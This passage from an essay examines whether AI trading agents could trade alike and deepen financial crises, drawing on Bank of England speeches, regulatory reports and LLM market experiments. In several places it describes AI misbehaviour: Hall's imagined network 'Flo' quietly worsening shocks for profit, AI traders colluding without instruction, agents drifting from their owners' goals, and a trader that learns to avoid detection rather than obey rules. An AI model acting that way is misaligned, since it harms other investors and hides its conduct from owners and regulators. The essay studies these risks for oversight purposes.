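Gary Gensler and Lily Bailey made an early version of the argument in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020), while Gensler was teaching at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks, programs with many layers of adjustable numbers, to find patterns in large amounts of data. Gensler and Bailey expected financial firms' models to grow alike because firms would train them on the same data and hire similarly educated people to build them. The models are also hard to interpret, so a shared weakness could go unnoticed.

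The closest precedent is the reliance on three rating agencies before 2008. Gensler, who chaired the SEC from 2021 to early 2025, came close to making that comparison in 2023. He told the *Financial Times* that investigators of some future crisis would probably trace it to a single model or data source that too many firms had relied on, perhaps in the mortgage market.

Jón Daníelsson, one of the academics who warned in 2001 that Value at Risk could make banks sell together, later extended that argument to AI with the economist Andreas Uthemann, adding a concern about speed. In a crisis, each institution must decide whether to keep its positions or sell before the others do. AI systems that expect the others to stay will buy, which calms the market, but if they expect the others to sell, they will all sell at once. Daníelsson and Uthemann therefore think AI could smooth out small shocks but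 intensify large crises, which could unfold in minutes or hours instead of days or weeks.

A faster crisis would be a serious problem for central banks. In 2022, the Bank of England started buying gilts two days after managers of liability-driven investment (LDI) funds warned it of trouble. A selling loop that lasted an hour would have ended before officials could agree on a response. Daníelsson and Uthemann suggest emergency facilities that start automatically under rules set beforehand, although firms that can count on such help may take more risk. The prediction that AI would speed up crises is plausible, since conventional programs caused most of the 2010 Flash Crash within minutes, but nobody has yet seen a financial crisis in a market run largely by AI.

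### Jonathan Hall's imagined traders

*Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) is the most detailed official account of how AI trading might go wrong. Jonathan Hall, a former trader and an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, presented the speech as a thought experiment about future systems, including two imaginary neural networks.

The first, "Val", buys what is cheap and sells what is expensive. Hall's argument about it has five steps:

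1. A firm trains Val on past prices and all the relevant information it can read, then adds limits on risk and losses.
2. Val earns more than human traders, so investors move their money to Val and similar systems, and the human traders leave.
3. Firms settle on the design that has worked best, and nobody has a financial reason to pay for a different one.
4. More money now competes for the same profits, so firms borrow more to keep their returns up.
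5. Something happens that the systems can't adjust to, and they all lose money together.

Hall became a trader in the mid-1990s, when banks were hiring mathematicians and physicists to do the kinds of trades that had made Long-Term Capital Management rich. He feared "1998 all over again". The fourth step also fits the quantitative equity funds of 2007, which could use more leverage to make up for shrinking profits.

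The third step is the least certain, and Hall calls it an intuition. He expects convergence because some of the variety among human traders comes from their limits. None of them can read everything, so they overlook different things. The formula in the first section for the variance of an average error shows why this could matter. Suppose people's errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.1, while the networks' errors have a variance of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.8. With very many traders, the variance of the average error is 0.1 for people and 0.24 for networks. The market would become less accurate, even though each network was much more accurate than any person.

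Hall's second imaginary network, "Flo", predicts what other traders will have to do. If it predicts that a fund will have to sell, it sells first, even when the price is already low. Traders did this to the portfolio insurers in October 1987, and others traded ahead of LTCM in September 1998. Hall suggests that a network rewarded only for profit could learn that unstable markets are the most profitable, and then act to make a shock worse. Flo's owners might not know it was doing this, whereas a human trader would know, and a regulator could look for emails. Hall also cites simulations in which AI traders learned to collude without being told to.

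His precedent for shared selling rules was flash crashes, in which high-frequency traders with similar loss limits set off waves of selling. He worried that this behaviour could spread to programs with much larger positions.

### From a thought experiment to official assessments

In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, published *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. The report listed correlated market behaviour as one of AI's main risks, along with dependence on a few suppliers, cyberattacks, and poor models and data. It put correlated behaviour on the agenda of regulators well beyond Britain, but added little to the theory.

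In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee published its own assessment, which separated two dangers that earlier warnings had often treated as one. The first was that banks and insurers using similar AI models to make loans or price insurance might all underestimate the same risk, which the committee compared to the collective mispricing of debt before 2008. The second was that AI might lead firms in financial markets to take similar positions and then sell together under stress. The committee also adopted Hall's idea that a trading model might learn to profit from instability.

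In early 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach. Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected this in her reply of 1 April. She wrote that firms had not yet adopted generative AI or AI agents in a way that threatened the financial system, but that the risks would probably grow, perhaps quickly.

In her June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) warned that AI agents, which carry out a chain of actions by themselves, could amplify volatility by responding alike to the same prompts or events, especially if their objectives drifted from those their owners had set. Regulators used to ask mainly whether a firm could use its models well. Breeden thinks they must now also ask whether anyone can observe and contain what all the agents do together.

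Hall addressed the subject again on 11 November in *Principals and Agents*, a Bank of England speech. According to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026), Hall warned that AI agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. The threat to liquidity has a precedent in August 2007. According to Khandani and Lo, the quantitative funds' losses grew then because fast traders had stopped making markets.

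Two weeks later, the Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* cited recent incidents showing how hard it is to control agents, individually and in groups. It also warned that shared technologies and suppliers were tying financial firms more closely together. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Financial Policy Committee thought agents could speed up both deposit withdrawals and investment sales, even if each agent did exactly what its owner intended. The portfolio insurance formulas of 1987 also worked as designed. The concern about deposits is closer to an old-fashioned bank run than to any of the crises in the earlier sections.

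Some officials are more optimistic. In its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024, the International Monetary Fund suggested that AI could also make markets more stable by improving risk management and deepening liquidity. In *Taming the Animal Spirits* (2025), two Federal Reserve economists, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, used laboratory experiments with language models to argue that AI agents might herd less than people do. Hall thinks it quite possible that AI will make markets more diverse at first and less diverse later.

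### Project Logos

The Bank of England is trying to settle part of this disagreement by simulation, in a joint project with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes the artificial market they are building. Some of its portfolio managers are large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on text that respond to written instructions, while others follow fixed rules. The researchers plan to compare how the two groups interpret information, divide their money between assets and respond to constraints, and find out what makes their decisions more or less alike.

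According to its poster, BIS's *Project Logos* will also test whether the managers amplify a shock and whether outside intervention can change their behaviour. The planned outputs are a working prototype and a report.

Project Logos does not appear to have published any results. The BIS listed it as ongoing in June 2026, and Business Quarter still described it as work in progress in late November.

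The comparison with rule-following managers is useful because portfolio insurers followed rules. But the published design doesn't include human managers, so it can't show whether LLMs herd more than the people they might replace. The results will also depend on the constraints the simulated managers face. If they have no debts and no clients who can withdraw money, they may all reach the same opinion without any having to sell.

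### How trading firms use AI now

Figures on AI in trading can mislead because they often describe much older technology than the warnings do. Hall cites a survey by the Dutch regulator AFM of Dutch firms that trade with their own money. Machine learning was widespread among them, but it mostly meant linear and logistic regression, which are decades-old statistical methods. The firms' models used recent prices, volatility and the orders waiting in the market, but no information about the companies whose shares were traded. An LLM agent might instead read a company's accounts and the morning's news, decide that the shares are too expensive, and sell them. Evidence that most trading firms use machine learning is therefore almost useless for estimating how many use such agents.

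Hall also understood that some firms used deep learning to discover trading signals, then used those signals in simpler programs whose behaviour they could predict. These firms could still end up with similar positions, but their programs are less likely to behave unexpectedly.

The broadest evidence on agents is the fourth joint survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave. They published it in October 2026 as *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*. The table gives its main figures on agents, as Business Quarter reports them.

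| What the firm's agents may do | Share of firms that completed the full survey |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

These figures cover agents used for any purpose, from answering customers' questions to trading. Breeden reports, based on a review by an industry body called the Financial Markets Standards Board, that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. But research can still create risk, because firms use it to form their opinions. If ten funds ask the same model which shares look cheap, they may buy the same ones even though people place every order.

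The survey also counts firms rather than money, so a few large firms with autonomous traders could matter far more than you would expect from the 2% figure. On the day of the 1987 crash, three firms did most of the portfolio insurers' futures selling.

Officials have so far consistently seen little present danger from AI. Hall told MPs in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, as the journalist Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Breeden's letter said much the same six months later, and in November 2026 the Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited. Officials' warnings concern what could happen if that use grows.

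### Halts, stop limits and kill switches

In June Breeden asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She posed this as a research question and did not propose a rule. Existing circuit breakers stop everyone from trading, whatever the cause of the fall. To stop only AI agents, exchanges would need to know which orders came from them, and the switch would also stop any agents that were buying.

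Hall wants each firm to give its trading systems stop limits and human supervisors who can switch them off. These controls are sensible for a single firm, but he also warns that similar stop-loss practices can make firms sell together. If twenty firms tell their agents to sell after a 5% loss, they share a selling rule, as firms did in 1987. Switching an agent off without selling its positions avoids the forced sale, but the market still loses a possible buyer.

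### Teaching agents the public interest

Hall has also suggested training AI traders to follow financial regulations, much as the AI company Anthropic trained a language model to follow a written "constitution". Exchanges or regulators could require this, although he isn't sure they need to, since managers are already responsible for what their programs do. Firms would have to repeat the training, because networks can forget what they have learned. They would also have to check that an AI trader values following the rules and hasn't merely learned to avoid getting caught. According to the Academy of Social Sciences' *Exploring the impact of AI in the financial sector*, Hall considers finance an obvious testing ground for AI alignment, partly because it already has an established set of rules for people.

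Obeying the law would help with manipulation and collusion, but much less with fire sales. Portfolio insurers in 1987 and LDI funds in 2022 could sell heavily without breaking any rule. Breeden goes further and asks whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. One simple way to do this would be to give an agent the score

score = its own profit − λ × the losses its trades cause others

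where λ is the weight on other people's losses. Suppose that selling today instead of next week saves the firm 3 and costs other investors 5. An agent with λ at 0 sells today, while one with λ above 0.6 waits. The firm that waits is worse off, so firms would have a reason to set λ at 0 unless a regulator made all of them raise it. The agent would also need to know who else owned the asset and how much they had borrowed, which no single firm can see. And if the firm has to meet a margin call by the evening, it may have to sell whatever λ is.

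### Shared suppliers and stress tests

The Treasury Committee wanted the British government to designate the major AI and cloud companies as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026, which would bring them under financial regulators' oversight. According to Breeden's letter, the government had not designated any company by April. The regime is meant for services that fail or are disrupted, so it is a poor fit for a model that works properly but gives all its customers the same advice.

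The committee also asked for stress tests specific to AI. Breeden agreed that such tests are valuable, and wrote that the Bank was analysing AI scenarios to inform its wider stress testing. Hall wants tests to explore how an AI trader reacts as well as whether its owner would survive. Researchers have found that a neural network can confidently label a panda as a gibbon after changes to the image too small for a person to notice. Hall asks whether a tiny price change could likewise turn a "buy" into a "strong sell". A test with a few large, round-numbered shocks could miss this, so he wants testers to search for inputs that make a model misbehave, and to repeat the search as the model changes.

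Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that the Bank may make AI-related turmoil the subject of its next system-wide exercise, after the current one on private markets ends in 2027. The article's unnamed sources said that the Bank had made no decision and was considering other subjects too. These exercises test many firms at once by asking them how they would respond to a shock. A firm that leaves its trading to an AI agent might not know how it would respond without running the agent through the scenario, ideally in a simulated market with other firms' agents.

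## Experiments on whether AI agents trade alike

Researchers have put AI agents into simulated markets and simple economic games to see how similarly they behave. The results seem to conflict. In some studies, LLMs make the same choices even when told to differ. In others, they follow the crowd less than people do, or identical copies of a model disagree. The results differ partly because the studies measured different things: whether agents reach similar judgements, copy each other's trades, or sell under the same rule.

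### Do better models trade more alike?

Ross and colleagues, including Andrew Lo, who co-wrote the studies of the events of August 2007, compared the trades of seven LLMs. They gave each model the same 64 descriptions of a market and asked how much it would buy or sell. The descriptions differed in the gap between a share's price and its fair value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. The researchers asked five times per description and averaged the answers.

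Any two sensible traders will buy a share at 100 if they know it is worth 120, and their agreement helps to correct the price. Ross and colleagues wanted to measure the similarity that remained after allowing for this, so they split each trade into two parts:

trade = λ × (fair value − price) + remainder

Here λ is how strongly a model responds to mispricing. They correlated the remainders for each of the 21 pairs of models and found higher correlations between models that scored better on general tests of ability. Ability and whether the two models came from the same company together explained about half of the variation between pairs, though coming from the same company made no significant difference. The average correlation was about 0.48, so by the formula for correlated errors in the first section, any number of such traders would be equivalent to at most about two independent ones.

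These 21 pairs are much weaker evidence than 21 independent observations. Each model appears in six pairs, so one unusual model can lower six correlations. If that model is also weak, the result will look like a general link between ability and similarity. The reported p-value of 0.001 is what an ordinary regression gives for 21 independent observations. A fairer test would shuffle the ability scores among the seven models many times and count how often a link this strong appeared by chance.

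The pattern could also arise if weaker models answer less consistently, because randomness lowers their correlations with every other model even when their underlying tendencies are the same. Averaging five answers reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The paper's appendix lists eight models instead of seven. One of them, GPT-5.4 nano, has the third-highest score on one test of ability and the second-lowest on the other, so the choice of models could matter a good deal.

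Larger studies of LLMs answering ordinary test questions make the finding more plausible. Ross and colleagues cite one study of more than 350 LLMs, which agreed on about 60% of their wrong answers, and another in which such agreement rose with ability. But seven models are too few to establish a link between ability and similarity in trading.

The remainder is not necessarily a mistake either. Two good models might both sell a little when analysts become pessimistic, which could be reasonable. Whether their similarity does harm depends on the market they trade in.

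### Sound information and false commentary

Ross and colleagues simulated a market for a single share whose fair value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. LLMs traded alongside "noise traders", programs that bought and sold at random. All the LLMs in a run were copies of the same model. When information about fair value was reliable, prices became more accurate as LLMs replaced noise traders. When all the traders were LLMs, the average pricing error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Errors were largest with Sonnet, the most capable of the three, because it traded least in response to mispricing.

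The researchers then gave every agent eight pieces of commentary each round, all claiming that the fair-value figure was 25–30% too high. An agent that believed this would value a share worth 120 at roughly 90, and sell when it should buy. With only LLMs in the market, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times those in a market of noise traders. Sonnet's orders moved the price towards fair value only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the commentary was neutral.

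This is good evidence that a shared source of false information can turn helpful traders into harmful ones. But the conditions were extreme, with no dissenting voice, and each setting was run only three times. The commentary also told agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured whether agents follow instructions. Because the agents in each run were identical, it did not test whether similarity between different models makes a market riskier. The paper's broader claim, that better models can create riskier systems, combines the result on 21 pairs with a market experiment that did not systematically vary the models' ability.

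### Following the crowd

People can also trade alike because they ignore their own information and copy others. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), the Federal Reserve study mentioned in the previous section, tested LLMs for this kind of herding by repeating an experiment that the economists Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 financial professionals in London.

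Eight traders take turns trading a share that will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each sees the earlier trades and a private hint that is right 70% of the time. The price starts at 50 and adjusts after each trade.

In one version, the price fully reflects the information in earlier trades. After two purchases it is 84, but a trader with a bad hint should value the share at 70 and therefore sell. In another version, the price adjusts slowly because the market maker doubts that the traders know anything. After two purchases it is only 58, while a trader with a bad hint should value the share at about 69. That trader should ignore the hint and buy, because copying the earlier buyers is profitable at that price.

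Hansen and Lee used four LLMs and averaged their results. Depending on the version, the LLMs followed their own hints in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. They traded the same way whatever their hint, or refused to trade, in 0–9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people. When the LLMs ignored their hints and traded, they mostly traded against the crowd.

The LLMs relied too much on their own hints and sometimes missed a profit by not copying others. Hansen and Lee therefore told them when theory recommended following the crowd, as a firm might do when adapting a model for trading. The LLMs then herded when it was profitable, though still not readily. A firm that tries to make its agents more profitable may therefore also make them more likely to herd.

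The LLMs also shared a weakness. They did well when a green hint meant good news and a red one bad news, but made very few rational decisions when the researchers swapped the colours. They had presumably all learned the usual meanings from human writing. A shared association like this could mislead many agents at once, even if none copied another.

Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, studied price bubbles. Their traders could hold cash at 5% interest or buy a share that paid an average dividend of 0.7 per period. The share was therefore worth 0.7 ÷ 0.05 = 14 throughout, but people in such experiments often bid the price far higher. Across 19 human markets, the average price typically differed from 14 by about 21. In markets of 20 copies of one LLM, the typical difference ranged from 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about 5 for GPT-3.5. A bubble formed in one of the three markets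 that mixed six different LLMs, though it was smaller than those in the human markets.

LLM traders also finished with more similar amounts of money than people did, which Henning and colleagues interpret as less variety in strategy. Final wealth is a weak measure of similarity in strategy, because traders with very different strategies can't gain or lose much from each other when the price barely moves. The correct price was also easy to calculate from the instructions, which isn't true of real shares, so an LLM's skill at this exercise may be a poor guide to how it would behave in a boom.

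### Withdrawing money from a fund

Bank runs and withdrawals from funds depend on what investors expect others to do. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had AI investors play a game in which each decides whether to take its money out of a mutual fund early. Withdrawing early brings a small payment. Staying can pay more, but early withdrawals leave less for the investors who remain.

In theory, every investor should redeem if the fund's investments are weak enough and stay if they are strong enough. In between, each investor does best by doing what they expect the others to do, so either everyone staying or everyone redeeming is a consistent outcome.

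The researchers compared LLMs with Q-learning algorithms, which have no written description of the game to reason about. These algorithms learn by trial and error, keeping a score for each possible action and updating it after seeing the result. When there was no risk that the fund would default, the algorithms learned to redeem from weak funds and stay in strong ones. When the researchers added default risk, the algorithms all redeemed, even from funds strong enough to justify staying.

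Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, attribute this to the "hot stove effect". The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how it works:

1. Redeeming always pays 1. Staying pays 1.2 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise, which is 1.08 on average, so staying is the better choice.
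2. An algorithm has a score of 1.2 for staying and gives each new result half the weight. A single default cuts the score to 0.6.
3. The algorithm now prefers to redeem. One good result from staying would raise the score only to 0.9, so it would need two in a row to change its mind.
4. It rarely gets them, because it seldom stays. Other algorithms have also started redeeming, which reduces what it earns when it does stay.

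The algorithms acted alike because they had learned from similar bad outcomes, and their reactions made staying in the fund less attractive for everyone. They did not copy each other or assess the fund in the same way.

LLMs avoided this trap because they calculated the average payment from the written rules. They did not redeem from strong funds. But when the fund's condition was middling, identical LLMs with the same instructions formed different expectations about what the others would do, and only some redeemed. Anand and colleagues see this unpredictability as a risk, but losing some investors would usually be less dangerous for the fund than losing all of them.

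Giving each LLM its own slightly inaccurate reading of the fund's condition made the LLMs behave more alike. An investor with a low reading can infer that others probably have low readings too and are likely to redeem. The LLMs redeemed when their readings fell below roughly the same level. That makes them easier to predict, but a small deterioration in a fund near that level could prompt many of them to redeem. The Q-learning algorithms still redeemed too often when given private readings.

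### Telling models to be different

If crowded trades are dangerous, a firm might instruct its agent to do something other firms aren't doing. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested how well LLMs can follow such an instruction in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*. They asked 16 LLMs and 301 people 12 open questions, such as naming any city or colour. Some participants could give any valid answer, some were told they would be rewarded for matching another participant, and some were told they would be rewarded for giving a different answer. The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer.

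| Instruction | Two people | Two copies of one LLM | Two different LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match the other participant | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from the other participant | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The LLMs understood the task and agreed less often when told to differ, but two copies still gave the same answer almost seven times as often as two people. Their written reasoning shows that many looked for an obscure answer, and two copies that reason the same way can easily settle on the same one. Similarly, if a hundred funds ask copies of one model for a share that other investors have overlooked, many of the funds may buy the same share.

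When Ballestero and colleagues had the models list up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random, agreement between copies dropped to 12%. Giving the models human personas did not lower agreement to the human level. When copies were told to differ, agreement ranged from 11% for DeepSeek-R1 to 93% for Gemma 3 27B.

People could earn a $1 bonus, while the LLMs were only told that they would receive a reward. Naming cities is also very different from choosing investments. However, the statistics are more careful than those for the 21 pairs. Ballestero and colleagues had planned to use a standard test, but realised that it would exaggerate the significance of their results because the observations were not independent. They used a resampling method instead.

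### Shared models or shared rules

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated a market in which AI advisers manage the savings of many people. Kohli, an independent researcher, wanted to know whether the main danger came from advisers that share a few underlying models or from advisers that use similar rules for reducing risk. The simulated advisers are simple programs rather than LLMs, and the results depend on several assumptions:

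- The advisers manage 5% of a market of 20 large US shares, whose underlying returns come from data for 1990 to 2022.
- Their trades move prices according to the square-root law.
- Each adviser's opinions are partly its own and partly those of its model. About 48% of the variation in the models' opinions is common to every provider, a figure taken from Ross and colleagues.
- Half of the advisers sell shares when volatility passes a target, much as a Value at Risk limit would require, and 30% halve their clients' holdings after a 15% loss.
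- Other investors don't anticipate the advisers' trades or step in to buy more when prices fall.

Kohli measured extreme selling by how far the advisers' trades pushed down the whole market in the worst 1% of five-day periods. In one set of runs, they pushed it down 1.4% when they managed 5% of the market. The next table shows how several changes affected this figure. At the start, one provider supplied about 80% of the advisers.

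| Change | Effect on extreme selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | +0.2% |
| Advisers spread each trade over five days | −24% |
| Advisers use varied settings for their risk rules | −52% |
| A cap limits the advisers' total trading on heavy days | −35% |
| Slower trades, varied settings and the cap together | −63% |

The effect of adding providers was too small to distinguish from zero. The combined measures reduced extreme selling by 59–70% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions, with no measurable harm to clients. Slower trading worked better for advisers that sold after losses, while varied settings worked better for those that sold when volatility rose, because they then reacted differently to the same figure.

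Adding providers made so little difference because the advisers mostly used their opinions to choose between shares. An adviser sells one share to buy another it prefers. If thousands of advisers agree, the prices of those two shares may move a lot, but the market as a whole barely moves. A risk rule, by contrast, makes them sell everything at once.

This result depends on what the opinions are about. Kohli also simulated false information that made models too pessimistic about shares in general. When it affected only the dominant provider, with about 80% of the advisers, their selling lowered the market by up to 1.05%. When it affected one of ten equal providers, the market fell by up to 0.19%. Having more providers helped a lot in this case, unless the same false information reached all of them.

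There is some evidence that real LLM agents would follow risk rules as mechanically as Kohli's programs. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) gave LLMs roles such as value investor or market maker in a simulated stock market, and the LLMs followed their instructions even when this lost them money. A shared selling rule could therefore have much the same effect whichever models the firms used.

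The simulation gives regulators good reason to look at risk rules as well as model providers. The 63% figure is much less reliable, because nobody yet has data on how AI advisers trade at scale, and patient buyers or traders who sell ahead of the advisers could raise or lower it.

### How far the tasks explain the conflict

Hansen and Lee's results are compatible with those of Ross and colleagues, because agents that never copy each other can still make the same mistake. In the herding game, the traders received independent hints. If all eight follow hints that are right 70% of the time, the chance that they all trade in the wrong direction is about 1 in 15,000, compared with 3 in 10 if they all receive the same hint. An LLM that relies on its own information makes a market more stable only if other agents have different information. Hansen and Lee deliberately left the effects of shared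 models to other research.

The disagreement among identical LLMs in the fund game is compatible with Ballestero and colleagues' apparently opposite finding, because the scales differ. Investors in the fund game had only two options, so if half redeem and half stay, two investors chosen at random still agree about 50% of the time. In the other experiment, 27% agreement counted as too much because there were so many possible answers. Identical models can therefore be unusually alike when naming a city and still split over whether to leave a fund.

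The findings on providers are also compatible. Ballestero and colleagues found that using two different models instead of two copies of the same model cut agreement from 27% to 8% when the goal was to differ. Ross and colleagues compared only different models, and found that it made little difference whether they came from the same company. A firm may therefore gain some variety by choosing a different model, but choosing one from a different supplier may not add more.

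Kohli's market had 20 stocks, while that of Ross and colleagues had one. In a market with one stock, agents that all have a low opinion of it have nothing else to buy, so their opinion moves the whole market. Kohli's agents could move their money to another stock. However, a fund that bought the unpopular stock with borrowed money can still suffer large losses while the rest of the market is steady, as quantitative funds did in August 2007.

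These studies used different tasks, so they don't settle whether more capable models behave more alike. Ross and colleagues found more similarity among more capable models, but some of the stronger reasoning models that Ballestero and colleagues tested were among the best at giving different answers when told to. Those models may still give similar answers without that instruction. To find out, researchers would need to give many models of varying ability the same trading task, with and without an instruction to differ.

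None of the LLM traders in these experiments had debts, so no lender could force them to sell. The Bank of England's Project Logos may provide some of the missing evidence.

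## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Each of the six episodes has a possible counterpart among firms that use AI, though some match more closely than others.

| Episode | What was shared | Leverage | Who had to sell | What stopped the selling | Nearest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio insurance, 1987 | A rule for selling | None needed | Insured pension funds | Probably the Federal Reserve's promise of cash, a pause in futures trading and share buybacks | AI advisers with the same loss limits |
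| Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), 1998 | Positions | About 26 at the start of the year | LTCM's imitators, then LTCM | A takeover by 14 firms | Funds that copy a successful AI trader |
| Quantitative equity funds, 2007 | Factors, and therefore positions | Commonly 4 to 10, counting short positions | Probably funds that needed cash or had reached lenders' limits | Sellers apparently finished and buyers returned | AI models that pick the same shares from the same data |
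| Credit ratings and the copula, 2007–08 | A belief about defaults | Up to 62.5 on AAA tranches under bank capital rules | Funds that could not keep downgraded securities, and indebted banks | Government rescues of banks | Lenders that judge borrowers with similar AI |
| Value at Risk, 2008 | A rule for limiting positions | About 25 at Lehman Brothers in late 2005 | Large banks, because of risk limits or lost funding | Government capital and central bank lending | Agents that measure risk with the same model |
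| UK pension funds, 2022 | Positions, and the way of financing them | Just under 2.4 on average | LDI funds facing margin calls | £19.3 billion of purchases by the Bank of England | Agents that run similar hedges with borrowed money |

### Tests that leave out the method's own effect

The comparison is closest where each firm tests a method by itself, on prices from before many firms used it. *Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) compares this mistake to one in the design of London's Millennium Bridge, which opened in June 2000 and soon had to close for 18 months. Walkers push slightly sideways with each step, and the engineers expected the pushes of a random crowd to cancel out. But when the bridge moved, everyone adjusted their stance at the same moment, which moved it more. Later tests found little swaying with up to 156 people on the bridge, but much more with 166.

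Danielsson and Shin argue that a market is more like poker than roulette, because the outcome depends on what the other players do. In their view, risk models treat it like roulette, where the bets don't affect the wheel.

A firm that tests an AI trader on past prices makes the same mistake. A fund that sells 1% of a day's volume in a typical share lowers the price by about 0.17%, according to the square-root law from the first section. If 100 funds use the same system and each sells that much, the price falls by about 1.7%, ten times what each fund's test assumed.

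Hall notes that LTCM's Value at Risk data did not go back to the volatile markets of 1987. A longer price history would have corrected that, but no price history includes the effect of a system that nobody had used yet.

Firms can retrain an AI model on recent prices, which include the effects of its trading. Meng and Chen (2026) argue in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* that this makes the data less useful, because the model learns partly from the results of its own trades. In their theory, a profitable pattern loses half its strength in about 18 months when 70% of institutions use AI, compared with five to seven years before AI. Those figures depend on assumed inputs, and their reported 42% rise in the similarity of institutions' portfolios comes from a simulation, not real holdings. Recent prices are also limited as a test because they may show what happens while funds build up a position, which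 tends to raise its price, but not what happens when they all sell.

The risk from AI advisers may not show up in ordinary market statistics. In Kohli's simulation, letting them manage 15% of the market raised its annual volatility only from 19.5% to 19.7%. Yet in the worst 1% of five-day periods, their trades pushed the market down by 2.2%, compared with 0.6% when they managed 1% of the market.

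AI may also make the problem more common. In *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, Tobias Adrian (2026), one of the economists who linked banks' leverage to Value at Risk, expects firms to write and test strategies faster, and to withdraw them faster when they disappoint. Firms would then try more strategies on the same price history, and several could abandon the same failing one at once.

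### New information and unpredictable reactions

The portfolio insurance formulas of 1987 sold shares at any price. An AI agent could read that pension funds were selling mechanically, conclude that shares were cheap, and buy. This is the best reason to expect AI to behave better than those formulas did.

However, false reports can mislead an agent that reads the news, though they can't directly affect a formula that uses only prices. When Kohli fed a false, pessimistic signal to every provider's model, the advisers' selling lowered the market by about 1.2%, whether one provider dominated or ten had equal shares. Ross and colleagues likewise found that false commentary turned helpful AI traders into harmful ones.

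Unlike a portfolio insurance formula, an AI agent's reactions can't be written down in advance. But knowing the formula was of limited help to buyers. *An Analysis of the Implications for Stock and Futures Price Volatility* (Grossman, 1987) explained the reason two months before the 1987 crash. Investors who might buy in a crash have to decide beforehand how much money to keep available, since they can't quickly get it back from investments such as mortgages. Without the price of a real put option to guide them, they could only prepare for an average amount of selling.

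Suppose the sales that follow a price fall are equally likely to be 5 or 15 units. Buyers who prepare for 10 are 5 short half the time. If the sellers are AI agents, the buyers also don't know what rule the sellers follow, so sales might be anywhere from 0 to 20 units, and the buyers could be 10 short. AI would therefore worsen a problem that already existed in 1987, when buyers didn't know how much selling to prepare for.

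Unpredictable sellers are harder to exploit than the portfolio insurers were, but other AI systems might be better than people at exploiting them. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research by Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein on how AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who, like the portfolio insurers, buy when prices rise and sell when they fall.

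Agents that react differently would also be less likely to sell together. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that AI models in public trading contests made "wildly different decisions" from identical instructions. In a live currency-trading test by the University of Hong Kong, three models each made more than 1,000 trades while another made about 200. These results suggest that different AI models trade differently, but they don't show how much variety would remain if most firms used the same model, or if all firms had reached a loss limit.

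### Earlier common suppliers

Financial firms depended on a few outside suppliers long before AI. Kohli cites an estimate that three AI providers received 88% of businesses' spending on models in 2025, a concentration similar to that of the three large rating agencies.

A rating agency could affect many investors at once, as S&P did when it downgraded General Motors and Ford in 2005. But a downgrade is public and names the borrower, so other investors know which bonds may come up for sale. An update to a language model can change its answers about thousands of companies, and nobody publishes a list of what changed.

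RiskMetrics, the Value at Risk method that J.P. Morgan gave away in the 1990s, was much more transparent than an AI model. A bank could see the formula, work out how it would respond to a 5% fall, and change the decay factor of 0.94, which sets how quickly old price changes lose weight. A bank that ran the formula itself could also keep it unchanged for as long as it liked. A setting like this can last for decades without anyone enforcing it, and Kohli's simulated advisers of 2026 still use 0.94.

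Vendors of equity risk models supplied only part of a quantitative fund's decision, because the fund chose shares with its own scores. An AI agent could choose the shares, estimate the risk and place the order, which would leave less room for differences between firms.

Risk-model vendors can also help detect crowding. MSCI's *Markets in Focus* used the company's American, Korean and Taiwanese models to examine the fall in AI-related shares in July 2026, and concluded that it looked more like investors leaving crowded positions than changing their minds about the companies. An AI provider could in principle learn more by counting how many customers receive the same recommendation, though trading firms would probably object to that.

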